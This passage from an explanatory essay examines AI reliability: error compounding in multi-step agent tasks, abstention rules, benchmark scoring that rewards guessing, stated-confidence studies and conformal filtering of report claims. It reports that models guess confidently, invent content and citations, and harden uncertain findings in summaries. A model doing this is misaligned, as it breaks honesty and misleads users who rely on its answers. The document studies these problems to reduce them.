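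Experiments that control the steps directly give a clearer answer. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but within 15 turns, fewer than half of the runs by Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, were still free of errors. Inserting mistakes into the record of earlier turns made later answers worse, even in much larger models, but not in models that reasoned before answering. In a separate test, GPT-5 could add up to 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, which would mean about one error in 10,000 additions if its errors were independent.

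Error-free runs become rare faster than a constant failure rate predicts only if accuracy falls before the agent makes its first mistake. Mistakes that lead to further mistakes make recovery harder, but they can't explain the faster decline because they matter only after the first error. The same is true of an agent's inability to undo its mistakes, which *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) suggests as a reason for the decline. Sinha and colleagues found an early drop in accuracy in smaller models, but the largest ones stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns when their record was free of errors. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, though these were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. A step may therefore be harder inside a long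 task than in isolation, and multiplying success rates from short tasks would then be too optimistic.

In the most direct test with realistic software tasks, multiplying the success rates for separate jobs greatly underestimated how often models completed long chains. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on small jobs that involved repairing failed requests to online services, both separately and in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the separate jobs, so multiplication predicts that it would complete about 35% of the 20-job chains. It completed 72.7%. For all the models together, excluding two groups of chains with many tasks that no model completed, the prediction was 41.4% and the result was 74.4%. For chains of two jobs, the prediction was almost exactly right.

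Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A chain counts as complete if the final job and the earlier results it depends on are correct, so an agent can skip some of the other jobs or get them wrong. Successful runs on the 20-job chains typically used only 14 tool calls. Wan and colleagues also suggest that success is correlated, because a model that handles the early jobs in a given setting tends to handle the later ones. In 77% of failed runs on 20-job chains, again excluding those two groups, the agent did the work correctly and only its final answer was wrong. Nearly all of these runs came from two of the nine settings.

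Long programming projects are harder for agents, but failures there are also concentrated in certain projects. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents had to keep building on their own code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of individual steps but completing only 18.5% of attempts at whole projects. Five independent steps at 56.8% would all succeed about 6% of the time. On 38 of the 69 projects, no model ever succeeded. For every model, the share of attempts still on track fell most sharply between the first and second fifths of a project. This is what would happen if agents failed early on projects that were too hard for them and did better on the rest.

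Multiplying the success rates of single steps can therefore overestimate or underestimate a plan's chance of success, depending on the task. It is safer to rehearse the whole plan, as KnowNo's calibration effectively does. One successful rehearsal is weak evidence. Every model that Wan and colleagues tested completed at least 85% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but the share completed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. To be 95% confident that a repair fails less than 5% of the time, the outage agent's designer needs 59 successful rehearsals in a row, each under conditions drawn independently from the distribution the agent will face. For a limit of 0.1%, the designer needs nearly 3,000.

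## Answering or abstaining on a single question

A model that answers a single question has only one claim to get right, and it can usually decline to answer. Giving an answer counts as accepting it, because the model asserts it to the user, and saying "I don't know" counts as abstaining. Suppose an engineer asks the outage agent what caused the outage, and its best answer is the faulty release, at a credence of 0.60. Whether it should give that answer depends on how bad a wrong answer would be compared with no answer.

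### When to decline

Engineers first worked on this problem for machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow described when such a machine should refuse to classify what it sees. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs E, and a refusal costs R, which is less than E. If the machine answers at all, it should give the most probable answer. If that answer has probability p, answering costs (1 − p) × E on average, so the machine should answer when

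p > 1 − R/E

If a refusal is a quarter as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.75 and the outage agent should decline to answer. Raising that ratio to a half lowers the threshold to 0.5, so the agent should name the release.

Chow's rule also produces the fewest errors for any given share of refusals. Suppose a machine answers a question whose best answer has probability 0.60 and refuses one whose best answer has probability 0.80. If it swapped the two, it would refuse just as often and make 0.20 fewer errors on average. The penalties for errors and refusals therefore determine only how many questions to refuse, and the machine should refuse those whose best answers are least probable.

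This assumes that the system has an accurate estimate of p and uses it. A language model's estimate may be poor, or the model may have learned during training to ignore a good one.

### Grading that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

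In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of this work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace such errors to two stages of a model's development. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, can only be memorised, and many appear too rarely for that. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

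Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but developers judge their models mostly by accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. A refusal then scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever the guess has some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even its instructions could lead a grader to rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

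The classic remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a refusal scores 0 and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. The same calculation that gave the threshold for belief shows that answering has a positive expected score exactly when p, the credence in the answer, is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so the outage agent should again decline to name the release when its credence in that answer is 0.60. If the agent has undone the release and the site is still down, its credence in a database failure is 0.825, and that answer has an expected score of 0.825 − 3 × 0.175 = 0.30.

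A grader can create the same incentive without subtracting points, by giving 0.75 points for a refusal and nothing for an error. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 0.75.

The effect on a whole test can be large. Suppose a model with calibrated credences takes a 100-question test. Its credence in its best answer is 0.95 on 50 questions, 0.80 on 30 and 0.40 on the other 20. The table shows its expected score under three policies.

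| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 79.5 | 20.5 | 79.5 | 59 | 18 | −105 |
| The 80 at 0.80 or above | 71.5 | 8.5 | 71.5 | 63 | 46 | −5 |
| The 50 at 0.95 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 45 | 40 | 25 |

The model knows the same amount in every row. Without a penalty, the policy with the most errors looks best.

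Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. Each declined the rest. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining scores zero, GPT-5-mini comes first with about −5 points per 100 questions to o4-mini's −56, though both would have scored higher by declining every question.

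Measuring calibration doesn't solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, give each answer 0% confidence and have no calibration error.

### Stating the penalty with the question

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. If a test doesn't state its penalty, the right level of caution is unclear. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring alongside the question. For example, the instructions might give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and 0.75 for "I don't know".

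They tested this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. They wanted to see whether each kind of grading would encourage a developer to adopt the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring unstated | The same with safeguard | Score at a stated penalty of 1 | The same with safeguard |
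|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty for errors, the safeguard raised every score. Kalai and colleagues report that it also helped when the question stated that errors carried no penalty, but that comparison is weaker because they replaced the safeguard there with a different procedure, which picked the better of the two answers and never declined.

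Much of the safeguard's benefit comes from the penalty itself, whether or not the question states it. With the safeguard, GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28 even when the question omitted the scoring. Stating the penalty also helped, because the models adjusted their answers to it. Without the safeguard, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

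The adjustment was too small. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. The models had the rule for when to answer, but they overestimated their chances, failed to apply the rule, or both.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty, so a model that follows stated rules well may still misjudge an ordinary conversation. Their scoring also allows only a correct answer, an error or a refusal. But a person can say "I would guess it was the release", and the outage agent can answer "the release or the database", which has a credence of 0.93 and passes even the 0.9 threshold. Both answers are more useful than "I don't know" to an engineer who needs to know where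 to look.

### How often current models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs *AA-Omniscience*, a test that penalises wrong guesses. It is designed to measure both what a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

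The current version has 3,000 questions and reports three main figures, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score rewards correct answers and penalises errors equally, on a scale from −100 to 100, so guessing pays above a credence of 0.5. The third figure is the "hallucination rate":

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

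The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate is the share of its failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of answers that are wrong.

The lowest rates on the firm's results page are 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

OpenAI's models have had much higher rates, though they have improved. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. In October the firm removed test questions that had become too easy, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the current ones. In November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model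 in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

A model whose answers are mostly right can still have a high hallucination rate, because the rate covers only the questions it did not get right. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the best net score, has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and gives a partial answer or none on the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, but only about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong. A model that got 10% of the questions right and 7% wrong and declined the rest would have a rate of about 8%, although 41% of its answers would be wrong. The third-lowest rate on the results page, 8%, belongs to a small model called LFM3-1.7B.

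A model can have a high hallucination rate even if all its guesses were reasonable. If Fable 5.2 had a calibrated credence of 0.87 in each answer it gave, Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.75 would favor answering, but the model's hallucination rate would still be about 57%. The rate is calculated only over the questions the model failed to answer correctly, and the model can't identify those in advance.

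The way the firm combines the figures can also lower a model's score when it learns more answers. In its overall Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a weight of 10% to accuracy and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate. A model that gets 790 of 1,000 questions right, gets 120 wrong and declines 90 earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.14 for its hallucination rate, or 10.04 in total. If it learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, its score falls to 8.0 + 2.0 = 10.0, because the same 120 errors now make up a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. A fixed penalty per error avoids this, since another correct answer always adds a point.

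### Does stated confidence measure credence?

To apply Chow's rule, a model or its user needs the probability that an answer is right. The easiest way to get one is to ask the model. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what the resulting number predicts. The procedure had three steps:

1. The model answered a question.
2. In a separate request, it saw the question and its answer and rated its confidence, either on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100.
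3. In a further request, it saw the question and its answer again and decided whether to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain.

The first two requests didn't mention the third. Kumaran also recorded the token probability of the chosen answer and calibrated it on separate questions. The main experiment tested four models without reasoning (Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3) on two sets of multiple-choice questions, for eight pairings of model and question set.

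Kumaran measured prediction by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For correctness, this is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose two correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The correct answer has more confidence in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would change the calibration but not the AUROC.

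AUROC can also measure how well confidence predicts whether the model later commits to an answer or withholds it. Kumaran subtracted the AUROC for correctness from the AUROC for this decision. The median gap was 0.13 for confidence on the ten-step scale, so that confidence predicted the model's decision better than it predicted correctness. For calibrated token probabilities, the median gap was only 0.018. Token probabilities also separated correct from incorrect answers better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the ten-step scale.

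The gap alone doesn't rule out that stated confidence is an estimate of correctness, because an ideal agent that follows Chow's rule would show the same kind of gap. Suppose such an agent has a calibrated credence of 0.9 in half its answers and 0.6 in the other half, and commits only to the first half. Its credences predict its decisions with an AUROC of 1 but predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, a gap of 0.30.

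### Testing other explanations

To address this problem, Kumaran tried to isolate the part of stated confidence that reflects evidence about the answer. For each pairing, Kumaran used a regression to remove whatever stated confidence shared with the calibrated token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision in all eight pairings (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness only about as well as chance (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from the token probabilities, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

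The gap also remained after adjustments for whether the answer was right and how difficult the question was. The standard instructions told models that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", and the gap remained when a neutral version left this warning out.

Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither what the model does nor whether it is right. That follows only if the noise affects the rating but not the decision. A model might use the same mistaken estimate for both, and its mistakes would then predict what it does but not whether it is right, which is the pattern Kumaran found. In several pairings, answers with a higher remainder were slightly less likely to be right. A misleading cue that affects both the rating and the decision could explain that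 too, and Kumaran suggests that models may rely on cues such as how fluent an answer is.

Whether stated confidence is a credence therefore depends on what a credence is for. The traditional betting measure identifies a credence by the choices it leads to. By that standard, stated confidence looks like a rather poorly informed credence, and Kumaran doesn't deny that it is a form of confidence. But a user who reads "90%" wants to know how likely the answer is to be right, and the number is a weak guide to that. It doesn't fully predict choices either, since the small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested often declined questions on which they had claimed at least 90% confidence.

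A designer can calibrate stated confidence by checking how often answers at each confidence level are right and moving the threshold accordingly. But this can't improve how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, which limits how well Chow's rule works. With an AUROC near 0.6, a model will withhold many correct answers to avoid a given number of errors. For models that answer without reasoning, token probabilities are a better signal than stated confidence, if the designer has access to them.

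The choice is less clear for reasoning models. Kumaran tested four of them on four datasets and found a positive gap for stated confidence in 15 of the 16 model-dataset pairings, with a median of 0.16. But in four of the seven pairings where token probabilities were available, stated confidence predicted correctness better. A reasoning model has often settled on one option by the time it writes its answer, so the probability of the final token reflects little of its earlier uncertainty.

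### Changing the decision from inside

Kumaran also examined internal activity in the two Gemma models. Probes of Gemma 4's activity just after its answer, before the request to commit or abstain appeared, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. Probes at the end of the question, before the answer, scored 0.68 and 0.53. Much of what determines the decision therefore seems to arise once the model has an answer to assess.

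To test for a causal effect, Kumaran used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. The pattern was the average difference in Gemma 4's activity between 100 answers with high stated confidence and 100 with low. Kumaran removed the part it shared with a similar pattern for token probabilities. Pushing Gemma 4's activity towards low confidence just before it decided whether to answer made it abstain more often. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. The pattern for token probabilities, with the shared part removed, also changed the decision.

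So something specific to stated confidence can influence whether Gemma 4 commits to an answer. Kumaran claims only that the confidence rating and the decision draw on a shared internal state, and the result doesn't show that giving the rating causes the decision. The steering test covered 200 questions and one model. In Gemma 3, the patterns for stated confidence and token probabilities were too similar to separate.

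The behavioural tests are also limited because they included no current frontier model and most of the questions were multiple-choice. The models also weren't told how bad an error or a refusal would be, so we can't tell from the results whether they set a sensible threshold.

### Asserting without believing

A model that guesses to earn marks may assert something it doesn't believe. Philosophers have long held that sincere assertion commits a speaker to belief, and they illustrate this with a puzzle from G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, yet it sounds absurd when someone asserts it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked whether language models understand why it sounds absurd.

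Twelve models judged whether an imagined speaker, Robin, made sense when she said one of Moore's sentences, which assert something and then deny believing it. Nearly all the models ranked these sentences below ordinary ones and above outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences didn't make them more acceptable, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words. In another version, Robin read the first half aloud from a worksheet and then added that she didn't believe it. This raised acceptance by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, far more than for the control sentences. The models could therefore tell asserting a sentence from reciting it.

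Zheng and colleagues then asked the models to take each side of a conversation. As speakers, the models followed the speaker's belief even when the evidence contradicted it. If the evidence showed rain but the speaker believed it wasn't raining, they would state only that it wasn't raining. As listeners, they predicted that a speaker in this position might utter Moore's sentence, which they would not produce as speakers. Reasoning made such mismatches more common, even though the name "Moore" appeared more than 89% of the time in the written reasoning of Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

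The questions were about imagined speakers, so the study doesn't show whether a model believes what it says when it answers a user. It does suggest that a model can know the rule for assertion and still apply it inconsistently. Training on tests may make this worse. A student who guesses in an exam misleads nobody, because examiners know that answers may be guesses, and Robin misleads nobody by reading from a worksheet. But a user who asks the outage agent what went wrong will take "the release" as an assertion, even if guessing was the best policy during the agent's training.

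## Reports that make many claims

Suppose an AI agent writes a report with 100 independent claims and has a calibrated credence of 0.99 in each. It should expect one error on average, and the chance that the report has none is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The agent has good reason both to assert each claim and to expect a mistake somewhere, like the author in the preface paradox.

### Three targets

A designer who wants reliable reports could be aiming at any of three things:

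- *Each claim is probably true.* Every claim has a credence of at least, say, 0.99.
- *The expected share of errors is low.* On average, at most 1% of the claims are false.
- *The whole report is probably free of error.* The chance that every claim is true is at least, say, 95%.

The 100-claim report meets the first two targets but not the last. The expected share of errors is the average of the claims' error probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent, so a high credence in every claim keeps it low. A low share of errors doesn't make every claim reliable, though. If the agent is certain of 90 claims and has a credence of 0.90 in the other ten, the expected share is still 1%, but a reader who relies on one of those ten has a 10% chance of being misled. An error-free report is much harder to achieve, since a 95% chance of one requires a credence of about 0.9995 in each of 100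 independent claims.

The right target depends on how people will use the report. An engineer who looks up which software version was running needs that claim to be true and may never read the others. Someone who uses a list of 100 past outages to see which system fails most often can tolerate a few wrong entries. Some errors may also be acceptable in ten holiday suggestions or a list of approved drugs that might treat a different disease (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024, *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*). A proof, a repair procedure or a diagnosis by elimination needs every step to be right. Even then, only the claims that the conclusion depends on have to be true together, so a long report may need a small set of claims with no errors and only a low error rate in the rest.

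### Errors in current research reports

Several companies sell "deep research" systems, in which AI agents search the web and write long reports with citations. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of financial reports, found that 10 to 20% of claims could not be verified from the sources they cited. One report stated that the British competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gave the date as 3 November. Unverifiable claims can also be true, so their share is not the share of false claims. Another report, for example, gave the correct price for a company takeover but cited a page that had never existed.

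*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other tests. In one, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, which used 100 tasks based on real requests, the best system scored 68% for factual accuracy and 65% for citation quality. These results date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer systems may do better.

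Errors can enter a report late in its production. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and Wang (2026) checked each agent's output against the material that agent had received. In a system called AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others, so checking only the other agents' notes would have missed most of them. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were invented content and the rest were citation mistakes.

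Checking every claim by hand is rarely practical. In a pilot for *DeepFact* (2026), some claims looked likely to take hours each to check. Even specialists in one area of language-model research were slower and made more mistakes when they checked a report on a neighbouring area.

### Deleting claims until the rest are probably right

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed a way to aim for error-free answers without checking each new one. It uses conformal prediction, the method that the robot planner KnowNo uses to decide when to ask for help:

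1. A language model answers a set of questions, and a further request splits each answer into separate claims.
2. The system scores every claim. In the version that worked best, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question, and a claim's score is the number of those answers that support it.
3. People label each claim as correct or not. For each answer, the system finds the lowest cut-off that would remove every incorrect claim.
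4. The system sorts these cut-offs and picks one that is high enough for the desired share of answers.
5. When a new answer arrives, the system deletes every claim that scores below the cut-off and merges the rest into a text.

Suppose there are 99 labelled answers and the target is 90%. Each answer has a lowest safe cut-off, and the system picks the 90th lowest of these. The new answer's lowest safe cut-off is unknown, but if the answer comes from the same source as the others, this cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The system's cut-off therefore has a 90% chance of being high enough. As with KnowNo's plans, each whole answer counts as one case, so its claims don't have to be independent. If the scores separate true claims from false ones poorly, the cut-off will be high and the system will delete many true claims.

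Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sets. For short biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers without an incorrect claim from about 25% to 80%. For questions that people had typed into a search engine, removing a quarter of the claims raised it by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, removing only a tenth produced a similar gain. In a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, the method removed his date and place of birth but kept the claims about his career. It removed every claim from a biography of a high jumper and replaced them with an admission of uncertainty.

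Mohri and Hashimoto also tried requiring only that a set share of the remaining claims be correct, such as 70% for biographies, but they found that this gained little.

### What the guarantee averages over

A 90% guarantee of this kind is an average over questions, so it could consist of 98% for famous people and 82% for obscure ones. It is also an average over the possible sets of labelled answers used to set the cut-off. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly chose half of their 50 answers at random to set the cut-off, the share of error-free answers in the other half had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. A designer who sets the cut-off from one small labelled set may therefore get a share well below the target without knowing it.

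Cherian and colleagues confirmed that the standard method's reliability varied with how many people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Their method lets the cut-off depend on features of the question and meets the target within each group the designer specifies. It kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. No method can guarantee the target for every question without strong assumptions, so the designer has to decide which groups matter.

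Two changes to the method kept more of the text. The first was to learn the best combination of four scores, which raised the share of claims kept on medical questions from 24% to 39% with a 90% target. Since this still removed most of the claims, the second was to fix the share to keep at about 70% and let the probability vary. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept nearly all of it. Across the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched how often the filtered answers were right. An answer counted as right if GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had written the answers, judged its claims to agree with a reference answer, which was sometimes also written by a model.

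A reader who sees "63%" can decide whether the answer is good enough for her purpose, but she still doesn't know which claim to doubt.

### Claims that rest on other claims

A filter that judges claims separately can delete a premise and keep the conclusion. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The step "p² is even" makes sense only if the earlier step "p² = 2q²" is kept.

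In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) had a language model draw a graph of which claims depend on which. When their filter deletes a claim, it also deletes every claim that depends on it, and they calibrate the cut-off on the sets of claims that survive this rule. On competition mathematics, 90% of the filtered answers were correct and properly supported, and the filter kept close to 80% of the original claims.

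The filtered answers were also better starting points for further work. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave them back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. With a 95% target, the error rate fell from 28% to 10%, compared with 26% when the filter had ignored the connections between claims. But at the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free answers included the correct final result.

The method needs text with a logical structure. For biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained circles, because one fact about a person's life seldom follows from another. The model that drew the graphs also did poorly on long answers. Only part of a research report has the structure the method needs, since a report lists background facts and then draws conclusions from some of them. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) extends the approach to scientific writing, but it too relies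 on approximate graphs, because an ideal graph would require perfect knowledge of the subject.

### How much survives a strict target

An empty answer contains no false claims, so these methods count it as a success. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) measured how much this matters for systems that search for documents in several rounds before answering. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on two sets of questions.

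| Questions | Target | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80% | 80% | 53% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 90% | 52% | 28% | 84% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 11% | 5% | 78% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 93% | 81% | 81% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 78% | 60% | 90% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48% | 31% | 95% |

On HotpotQA, raising the target from 90% to 95% removed most of the remaining answers and didn't make the rest more reliable. However, the experiment exaggerates this loss because Rehman and Yeh set each cut-off with only 30 answers. At a 95% target, the formula picks the highest of the 30 answers' cut-offs, so one confident mistake can determine how much the system deletes from every later answer. They also used two small, older models.

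The guarantee can fail if the new answers differ from the labelled ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set the cut-off with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to a smaller model's answers. The share of error-free answers could then fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the labelled answers brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. They also found that small models that only judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

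These problems are worse for research reports, since each one may cover a new topic. Labelling 99 reports of 100 claims each would also mean checking 9,900 claims, which is about five years of full-time work at an hour per claim. Longer reports are also more likely to include a false claim with a high score, which raises the cut-off.

A low share of errors may be a more realistic target. *IntroConformal* (2026) limits the expected share of false claims in responses from models that describe images. Deleting claims doesn't always lower this share. For example, removing a true claim from a response with nine true claims and one false one raises it from 10% to about 11%. The target also isn't always achievable. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested related guarantees on several tasks. Of the 51 guarantees its most basic method could give at strict targets, 47 were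 for output in JSON, a structured data format.

### Marking doubt instead of deleting

A filter may remove a claim that qualifies another, and the reader can't see that it is missing. Suppose the outage agent's report says "the database passed its tests" and then, with less confidence, "the tests may not have covered the backup server". If the filter deletes the second claim, the first is still true but more likely to mislead.

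The system can leave a doubtful claim in the text and flag it for a person to check. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) does this with citations, using a conformal cut-off meant to guarantee that a chosen share of the unsupported ones are caught. The guarantee held on new cases like those used to set the cut-off. Unsupported citations were harder to catch when the cited passage was on the right topic but didn't support the specific claim. Recalibrating on such cases restored the guarantee, but people then had to review more citations.

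Hedging also keeps the claim. "The release may have caused the outage" is a weaker claim than "the release caused the outage", and the agent can assert it at a credence of 0.60. But readers need to know what the hedge means. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) grouped the answers that two models gave from memory by the wording they used:

| Wording | Qwen: share correct | Llama: share correct |
|---|---|---|
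| "I am confident", "certainly" | 80% | 71% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 42% | 51% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28% | 30% |
| No hedge | 59% | 61% |

Qwen's hedges were in the right order, but the answers it called "likely" were wrong more often than right. 67% of its answers had no hedge, and readers could not treat those as confident. The answers were short, so the figures may not apply to long reports. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models hedged little because they favoured sounding helpful and decisive.

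Numerical labels are more precise. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, the confidence levels the system attached to its notes had an average calibration error of 0.01 to 0.05. Numbers also let each reader apply her own threshold, as Jeffrey wanted, and add up the error probabilities of the few claims she needs. For all 100 claims, that sum is too large to be useful, so the agent would have to estimate the reliability of the whole report separately.

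A general warning such as "this report may contain errors" is easy to write and usually true, but it is equally true of good and bad reports. Adding a number makes it more useful. For the report with 100 independent claims, each with a credence of 0.99, the agent could write that at least 97 are right, a statement that has a 0.98 probability of being true. This helps a reader who cares about the share of errors, but not an engineer who relies on a single claim.

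For most research reports, I would expect numerical labels plus a statement about the whole to serve more readers than deletion does.

### Qualifications lost in summaries

Hedges and labels help only if later rewrites keep them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping a quantity, so that a result about some people becomes one about people in general; changing the past tense to the present; and turning a finding into a recommendation.

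Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. DeepSeek's summaries of them contained one in 46 cases, and in 87 when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. The same instruction increased the number for most of the models tested with it, though it reduced the number for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 31 to 24. Claude models broadened conclusions least overall. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts.

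A broader conclusion can still be true, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the evidence justified it. For example, "the drug reduces pain" may be a fair reading of a trial in which it reduced pain. The models they tested also date from early 2025 or before, but later studies that looked directly at expressions of uncertainty found the same tendency.

*Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested whether models preserve a doctor's uncertainty about a diagnosis. When Claude Haiku 4.5 summarised clinical notes, it turned about 42% of the uncertain diagnoses it kept into definite ones. A prompt designed to prevent this lowered the figure to 25%. Few errors turned definite diagnoses into uncertain ones. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that most of the models it tested made claims sound more certain when they rewrote them. For scientific texts, most of the change came in the first rewrite,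 but for medical texts it grew with each further rewrite. Earlier research suggests that people do this too, with media reports inflating around 30% of scientific findings.

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The test covered one model and one publisher. An agent that can't get past a paywall may overstate a result in its report even if it represents the abstract faithfully.

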